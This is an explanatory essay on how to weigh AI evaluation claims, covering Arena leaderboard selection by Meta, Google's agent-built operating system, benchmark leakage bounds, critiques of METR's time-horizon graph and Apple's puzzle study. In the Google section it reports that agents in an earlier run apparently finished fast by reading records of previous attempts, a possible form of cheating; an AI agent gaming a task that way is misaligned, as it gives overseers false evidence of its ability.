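Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model 10 points ahead should win just over 51%.

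In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on this leaderboard. But the score came from an "experimental chat version", not the released model. According to The Decoder, the experimental version dropped to fifth place when the leaderboard adjusted for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters.

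The allegation that the ranked model differed from the released one is true, and Meta acknowledged it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then made a broader allegation. In a sample of contests collected from January to March 2025, it identified 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing on the leaderboard, and ten from Google. Companies did not have to publish these models' scores, so they could test many versions, release the best and not disclose the others.

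This inflates ratings even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that a company enters ten of them, and that each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some versions will be lucky and some unlucky, and the company will choose the luckiest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen version should land about 15 points above its true level. The effect grows slowly with the number of versions:

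| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

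Arena replied that the two scores did not differ meaningfully, since their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its best score takes advantage of such random variation.

Arena had a better answer to the paper's estimate of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures can't rest on the same assumptions, because the first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Both standard deviations are much larger than the error in the experiment with identical models. Arena called the simulation's variance "arbitrarily chosen" and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new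 votes came in.

New votes shrink the effect because the lucky early votes become a smaller share of the total. But a company announces its ranking at launch, when the inflation is largest. Arena seems to have accepted part of this point. It said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

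Arena also argued that it is good to help companies find their best model. When versions differ in ability, part of the gain from choosing the top scorer is real. If the versions' true abilities and the measurement error each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of ten would score about 22 points above average, and about half of that would be genuine. Meta's second place also need not have been luck, since the company had tuned the experimental model to appeal to voters.

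Arena did not deny that private testing took place. It said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part, but Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had. Willison complained that Arena's first response on social media had not addressed the issue of picking the best of many versions. How much Meta gained remains unknown because Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of its 27 models. Arena or Meta could answer this by publishing the scores.

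If the number of hidden versions is unpublished, an outsider can still calculate how many it would take to explain a lead. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) did this for benchmarks with fixed questions. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so trying many of them helps less than the table above suggests. In their examples, 27 related versions required the same allowance as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

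They also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on a different leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 were too small to distinguish from chance, even if nobody had tested hidden versions. A critic who suspects selective reporting behind a two-point lead may well be right, but often doesn't need to make that accusation to challenge the lead, because ordinary sampling error could explain it.

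### When the company keeps the evidence

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of AI agents had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, and that it could run a version of the game Doom. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model. According to Google, the job took 93 agents, 15,314 model calls and $916.92 at public prices, and the agents worked "from a single prompt" without further human guidance.

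Within days, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues objected in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody else could check its account. Google also hadn't said how many attempts it had made or what it counted as human help, and it hadn't compared the code with the many simple operating systems that students and hobbyists have put online.

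Readers could use the missing prompt, code and logs to check different things. They could see from the prompt how much of the design came from people. They could search the code for copied passages and test how well the system works, and they could check the logs to see whether the agents had downloaded anything and whether anyone had stepped in.

There was particular reason to ask about copying, because Google itself reported that an earlier run had finished suspiciously fast when the agents read records of previous attempts. Google said it then added safeguards and started again. The agents could still have cheated this way in the final run, but nobody has shown that they did.

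One objection may rest on a misreading. Rabanser and colleagues called the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google admitted later in its post that the prompt ran to "many thousands of lines". But that phrase comes from a passage about how Google organised the agents, and probably refers to the standing instructions for roles such as reviewer and auditor, not to the request a user would type. If so, the single-prompt claim is literally true, although people still wrote thousands of lines of instructions that most readers of the headline wouldn't have imagined. Releasing the prompt would clear this up too.

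None of this shows that Google's claim is false. A fact counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Companies seldom publish the logs behind a product announcement, whether or not the announcement is accurate, so missing logs are only slight evidence of a problem. They mainly mean that readers have to take Google's account on trust, so it is more accurate to call the claim unresolved than debunked.

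The critics did not treat it as debunked either. Rabanser and colleagues wrote that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader asked in the comments how that could follow from a report that nobody could check. The question is fair, and the answer depends on how much one trusts Google to describe its own run honestly. Its claim that the agents worked for a long time is easier to trust than its claim that they copied nothing, because Google could hardly have been mistaken about the running time but might not have noticed copying.

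Outsiders can do some checking, because Google offered the same arrangement of agents to customers on its $200-a-month plan. Someone could ask the agents to build an operating system, then publish everything. A success would support Google's claim, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the prompt would differ from Google's.

Later results also bear on the broader claim about what teams of agents can do. In August 2026, Google (2026) reported that agent teams running a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, and the proof was verified in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Google also reported that the agents had sped up Eigen, a public software library, and that the improvements had become part of it. Anyone can run a Lean proof or read Eigen's code. These results do not show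 who or what wrote the operating system in May, but that demonstration is no longer the only evidence that teams of agents can do long technical projects.

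## Work out how much the flaw could change the result

A real flaw can make almost no difference, so the next step is to calculate the most it could have changed the result. This calculation, called a sensitivity bound, often takes one line of arithmetic, and an outsider can do it without access to the AI system.

### Leaked questions

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data, and that the model scored s overall. At worst, it answered every leaked question correctly from memory. Those answers contribute c to its score, so it earned the other s − c on the clean questions, which make up 1 − c of the test. Its score on the clean questions is therefore at least:

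(s − c) / (1 − c)

If a model scored 80% and 10% of the questions leaked, it got at least 70 of every 90 clean questions right, or 77.8%. If half of the questions leaked, it got at least 30 of every 50 clean questions right, or 60%. The same leak can inflate a low score by more, because a weaker model would have got more of the leaked questions wrong if it hadn't memorised the answers.

| Reported score | Lowest clean score if 10% leaked | If 25% leaked | If 50% leaked |
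|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 90% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 73.3% | 60% |
| 60% | 55.6% | 46.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 22.2% | 6.7% | 0% |

You can also work backwards to find how much leakage a critique requires. If correcting for leakage would lower a score from s to r, at least (s − r)/(1 − r) of the questions must have leaked. So a critic who says that leakage alone explains why one model scored 80% and another 70% implies that at least a third of the questions leaked to the first model.

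The bound covers only the clean questions, and the leaked ones may have been harder. If the model had not seen the leaked questions and had failed all of them, its score on the whole benchmark would have been s − c, or 70% in the first example.

The bound is also little use when most of the questions may have leaked. Microsoft's diagnostic system got about 260 of 304 published cases right, and the researchers had held out the 56 most recent. If the system had memorised the other 248, it would have solved only 12 of the 56, or 21%, which is about how well the doctors did. Arithmetic alone can't rule this out, but the system's actual accuracy on the 56 was far higher than 21%. Measured performance on clean questions is better evidence than the bound.

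### Sampling error and wrong answer keys

Chance can affect a score more than the disputed flaw does. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. On 400 questions the margin is about 4.5 points, because halving it takes four times as many questions.

If two models of about this ability answer different sets of 100 questions, the gap between their scores has to reach about 13 points before it is unlikely to be chance. If they answer the same questions, the margin of error depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. Suppose model A gets 78 right and model B gets 70. If A alone solved 10 questions and B alone solved 2, the 8-point gap has a margin of about 7 points, so it is probably real. If A alone solved 24 and B alone solved 16, the margin is about 12 points and the gap could easily be luck. Both cases have the same headline scores,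 so a reader needs the results for each question to tell them apart.

Wrong answer keys can raise or lower a score. If the key is wrong for 5% of questions, a model with a reported score of 80% could have a true score anywhere from 75% to 85%. Wrong keys usually lower scores, because a model loses the mark when it gives the right answer and seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key. If a share w of the questions is faulty and a model that scores s overall failed all of them, its score on the sound questions is s/(1 − w). OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that scored 80.9% and failed all 82 would have solved about 97% of the rest.

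These effects can combine. If the model that scored 80% was tested on 100 questions and 10 of them had leaked, removing those 10 could lower its score to 77.8%. With only 90 questions left, sampling error means its true score could be as low as 69%. Sampling error is the larger problem here, and a critic who complained only about the leak would miss it.

### How METR's time-horizon graph works

Few results have attracted as many objections as the time-horizon graph from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure it plots, a model's 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. This is how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Many people treat the graph as their best evidence of how fast AI is advancing. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity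 of AI time horizons*, the graph helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 take people a few seconds, 157 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and five are research problems that take at least eight hours.

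METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

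Each AI attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, but the curve is so shallow that its 80% horizon is only a little over an hour.

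The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster, so it's a common mistake to read the horizon as the time an AI can work on its own. The 50% success rate also applies across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

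Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon has grown exponentially. In the original graph, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Among more recent models, it has doubled about every four months.

### Nathan Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer in January 2026, Witkin argued that the graph "cannot be saved". Most of his case is about the human times, because an AI's horizon can be no more accurate than the times used to calculate it.

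METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original graph used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks from the main set, or about three per task, and many people attempted several tasks. Witkin objects that one cannot generalise from so few people, all from a single social circle, to "humans" or even to software engineers.

Witkin also objects that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slower testers earned more. METR offered bonuses too, but only the fastest person on each task received one for speed. The incentive is less clear than he suggests. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, the speed bonus would be $300. For one of three equally fast testers, a one-in-three chance at that bonus is worth $100, which is more than the $75 from taking an extra hour. But a tester with no chance of being fastest had a reason to go slowly.

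Another objection is contamination. Witkin estimated that about a third of the tasks in the main set had public solutions and almost two thirds carried some risk that models had seen them in training. He based these estimates on the 21 of 35 task families he could identify, so the shares of individual tasks may differ.

His most striking evidence comes from METR itself. When METR timed people working on real issues from its own software, the software's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. METR also found in recordings of 50 attempts that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

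All of this is good evidence that an expert who already knew the code would finish faster than METR's human times suggest. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for such a person, and says to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. That is a reasonable comparison for an AI that also starts without background knowledge, but not for a company that wants to know whether AI can replace an experienced maintainer. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

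### What each correction does to the horizon

Witkin did not calculate how much his objections would change the results, but later analyses make that possible for several of them. In March 2026, Alexander Barry reworked the statistics in a research note for METR. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results.

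| Correction or stress test | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a mistake in the curve fitting | Up to 20% lower for recent models | METR |
| Use private tasks only | Usually within 5–10% either way; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Allow for random error in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |
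| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

The fitting mistake was a penalty in METR's calculation that made every curve slightly too shallow, which METR corrected on 3 March. The slope matters because METR had few long tasks, and none over 30 hours, to show where the curves of the best models should fall. Barry demonstrated the problem by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

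The private-task test gives some evidence about contamination. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' horizons barely changed, and some rose. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of research problems on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. The test doesn't fully answer Witkin's critique, because it was run with only about 15% of the tasks classed as public. Witkin counted many more, probably because he included tasks whose solutions other people had put online.

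Random error in the human times tends to inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too long. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4.

Witkin was right that METR's published margins of error ignore uncertainty in the human times. METR calculates them by redrawing its tasks at random and refitting the curve, while keeping the human time for each task fixed. He predicted that margins for the human times would be "enormous". When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the margins on the horizons widened by 14%. That figure covers random differences between testers, but not the possibility that the whole group was slower than it should have been, which the last row of the table addresses.

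Some of METR's choices shortened the human times. It left out failed attempts, even though a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. It also used the geometric mean. Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main creators, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that an ordinary average would have made the human times about 25% longer. Witkin lists flaws that would inflate the horizons but omits these two choices, which would lower them.

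One can also apply several corrections at once. Using only private tasks and adjusting for random error in the human times, Barry got 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, less than half the published 12 hours. METR's own 95% interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally. Anyone who quotes the horizon as "12 hours" without the interval claims more precision than METR did.

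### Why the level can be wrong and the trend right

Most people who cite the graph care about how quickly the horizon is growing. An error in the level may leave that untouched. Suppose that every human time is too long by the same factor, k. Every horizon is then too long by k as well, and the whole line moves down without changing its slope. AI systems still reach any given horizon, but later. The delay is the number of doublings it takes to make up the factor, multiplied by the doubling time:

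delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

| All human times too long by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 2.3 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 15 months | 29 months |

A tenfold error would ruin most measurements, but it moves this forecast by about a year at the faster rate. Nobody has shown that hourly pay led every tester to take twice as long as necessary, but if it did, the forecast date would be less than four months later.

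Witkin had heard this reply and argued that the errors vary with task length. An expert can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might do a long one in a fraction of the time. If so, METR overestimates the length of its long tasks, and the horizon has grown more slowly than the graph shows.

His reasoning is sound, and we can work out how much difference the flaw would make. Suppose that the true time is the measured time raised to the power 0.8, with both in minutes. A one-minute task still takes one minute, but a measured hour becomes 26 minutes and a measured 12 hours becomes 3.2 hours. Each doubling of the measured time is 0.8 of a doubling of the true time, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.6/0.8, or 4.5 months.

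That seemingly small change can delay a forecast by about a year. If a model has a measured horizon of 40 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in just over 7 months. With the correction, the model starts from a true horizon of 8.4 hours and progress is slower, so it takes about 19 months.

A larger distortion would slow the trend further. If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks and ten times too long for 12-hour tasks, with the error rising smoothly in between, growth would still be exponential, with a doubling time of about 5.5 months. An error of this kind can therefore invalidate a forecast for a particular year much more easily than the claim that AI systems are improving quickly at such tasks.

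In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is at most about 11 days.

The long-run trend is also more robust than claims that progress has recently sped up. Several of Barry's corrections lower the newest models' horizons and leave older ones almost unchanged. Suppose a correction halves only the latest horizon. If horizons double every seven months, they double about ten times in six years, and losing one doubling lengthens the average doubling time from seven months to just under eight. But if the evidence for a four-month doubling time comes from a single year, it covers only three doublings. Losing one lengthens the doubling time to six months, which removes most of the apparent acceleration.

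Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, raised a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship between task length and difficulty without this assumption, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. It was close to what METR assumed over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

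Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. It beat the simpler method on all 12 measures they used. The estimates changed most for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published margins. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agreed. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also took the human times as given, so their work neither supports nor weakens Witkin's main complaint.

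METR has found similar exponential trends in other areas, although Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to use a computer by looking at the screen. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replied that these results are not independent support, because many of the human completion times behind them are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a fair reason to give the agreement less weight, but it doesn't show that the trends are wrong.

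Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models of progress to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Someone who accepts the measured trend therefore still needs a separate reason to believe it will continue.

### The bias that remains untested

The reanalysis on LessWrong could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, because a typical professional would have needed longer. The true horizon would then have grown faster than the graph shows. Witkin's concern about experts implies the opposite bias, that the human times for long tasks are too long. Either bias would change the doubling time, though the two might partly cancel out.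 ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the first bias.

A bias would matter most on the long tasks, which also have the least evidence behind them. When METR (2026) released its enlarged task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, had said that if METR consistently over- or underestimates how long these tasks take people, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

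Cost is one reason for the gap. At the rates Witkin quotes, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses, and METR needs several successful attempts to get a reliable time.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By May 2026, the best models had exceeded the range that the graph could reliably cover, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

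The update includes much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. Critics who accept the trend but think the human times are ten times too long should therefore expect AI to finish tasks that really take a working week about a year from now.

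METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sampling error applies to these failures too. Zero successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, while zero in 100 rules out anything much above 3%. Still, the result supports critics who say a long time horizon on automatically scored tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment on other work.

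The day after the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the METR trend with AI companies' internal figures. Naam used a general index of benchmark scores to estimate the time horizons METR's method would give for particular models. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found for its own research work and 41 times longer than Google's.

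If the gap were a constant factor of 33, the real-world trend would run about 18 months behind METR's. Naam argues that the gap is widening, but the evidence from OpenAI covers only June to October, little more than one doubling. As with the recent acceleration, a modest error in the first or last measurement could change whether the gap appears to be widening.

The 80% figure is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Real research includes requests that nobody could complete as stated. If these are 15% of the work, an AI must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, the horizon at 94% is about a tenth of the horizon at 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of about 10, leaving about 3 for everything else. Whether they do depends on how common such requests are at OpenAI and Google.

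## Hold findings of AI failure to the same standard

An AI system that writes out a correct solution to a puzzle it hasn't seen before can solve that puzzle. If it gets the puzzle wrong, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have worded the request badly, withheld a tool, capped the length of the answer or marked a right answer wrong. A single failed test therefore shows only that the system did not pass under those conditions.

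A success is evidence of ability only if it didn't come from something like a leaked answer or a lucky guess. Even then, a single success doesn't show how often the system would succeed again. Someone who needs a system to work every time can learn a lot from its failures, whatever their cause. The asymmetry between successes and failures matters most when someone claims that a system cannot do a task at all.

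### When repeated failure is good evidence

Every part of elicitation can hide an ability. A model may misread one wording of a question and understand another. It may fail at long arithmetic in its head and succeed with a calculator. It may run out of room before it finishes. The number of attempts matters as well, since a system that solves a problem one time in ten has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 25 attempts. (Extra attempts are useful in practice only if somebody can pick out the right answer.)

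Critics can also be too quick to blame a model's failure on poor elicitation. "You prompted it badly" is a guess until someone finds a prompt that works, and anyone with access to the model can look for one.

Repeated failure is good evidence of inability if a capable model would probably have succeeded at least once. If a capable model would fail with half of all reasonable prompts, it would fail with all five of five independently chosen prompts only about 3% of the time. But if every attempt shares the same fault, such as a length limit too short for any correct answer, a capable model will fail every time, and another 500 attempts would add no evidence.

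A finding that an AI system can't do a task is most convincing when the testers have shown that the task is possible under their test conditions, varied the prompts and tools, and read the logs to confirm that the system made a real attempt. The finding is stronger still if people who want the system to succeed, such as its developers, have also failed to get it to do the task.

A 2023 test greatly exaggerated a decline in GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers because every number in the test was prime. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that the model's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people took this as proof that it was getting worse. But on that test, a model that always answered yes would score 100% and one that always answered no would score zero, even though neither could tell primes from non-primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash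 Kapoor tried non-prime numbers and found that GPT-4's usual answer had switched from yes to no. When Chen and colleagues later included both kinds of number, they found a smaller drop, from 84% to 51%.

### Apple's four puzzles

The most famous finding of AI failure came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and because models may have seen the questions in popular mathematics tests. There were four:

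- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
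- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues tested four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, they also ran Claude without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out long working. They analysed 25 answers per model for each size of puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

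On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and essentially none with nine.

Two other results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy did not improve. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

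### A knockout blow?

The paper's most influential endorsement came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he called the paper "pretty devastating" to large language models. He argued that if a billion-dollar system can't solve a puzzle that an AI program solved in 1957, such models have only a remote chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can. He later reported that more than 150,000 people had read the essay. The Guardian ran an adaptation with "puzzles a child can do" in the headline, and Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, published the essay as *A knockout blow for LLMs*.

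The Apple reasoning paper's title probably helped it spread. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes Willison's view that the title attracted people who already thought language models were overhyped.

Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but answered that we build computers to do what people can't do reliably. That is a fair demand to make of a machine, but it doesn't support his comparison with a child. He wrote that a bright, patient seven-year-old could solve the puzzle with practice, and gave no measurements. A child with a wooden toy can see the disks and take back a mistake, whereas the models Apple tested had to list every move in a set format. Apple did not test any people for comparison.

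### Whether the answers were too long

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus within days of Apple's paper, argued that Apple had mistaken limits on output length for limits on reasoning. We can calculate how long each answer has to be from Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move. The last two columns show how often a model would write a perfect answer if it got 99% or 99.9% of individual moves right and its errors were independent.

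| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Perfect answers at 99% per move | Perfect answers at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

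The objection is right for 15 disks. A complete answer is five times the 64,000-token limit, so Claude and the DeepSeek models would have failed however well they reasoned. The limit also rules out 13 disks, and 12 if a model writes the full list of moves once in its working and again in its answer. Apple's revised version of the paper omits everything above 12 disks.

But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the answer takes up 4% of the limit, as Marcus correctly pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

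Lawsen's first version seemed to explain the failures at eight disks. Lawsen assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves every time it added one. M moves would then take about 5M² tokens, so a 64,000-token limit would allow only six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers objected that models don't write this way. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse happens "well before" the limit, but said the general conclusion "remains unchanged".

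Lawsen argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and cited a rerun, posted on X, in which a model said it would shorten its list of moves to keep the answer from being too long. This probably explains some of the failures on large puzzles, and perhaps why the models wrote less working. It doesn't explain the failures on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi well, because in Apple's automated check the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. Stopping early wouldn't by itself cause errors near the start of an answer. A model that cut its working short might still write a careless list, so ruling this out completely would require the logs.

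Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, the pair did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

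### Whether small errors add up

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lay in the puzzle's structure, but their set-up also let errors accumulate. Although splitting up the answer removed the length limit, the model still had to get all 255 moves right, and nothing corrected its mistakes.

Accumulated errors can look like a collapse in a model's ability, even when it handles each move equally well. In the table, a model with 99% accuracy per move solves 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk ones. Even at 99.9% per move, it would write a perfect ten-disk answer only 36% of the time.

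That calculation raises p, the accuracy per move, to the power of the number of moves, which is correct only if one mistake doesn't make others more or less likely. Apple's own results suggest that Claude made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle, as well as having more chances to make them. It was almost perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% per move if "almost perfect" means 95%. With eight disks, it made its first mistake around move 40 or 50, which implies a rate of about 2%.

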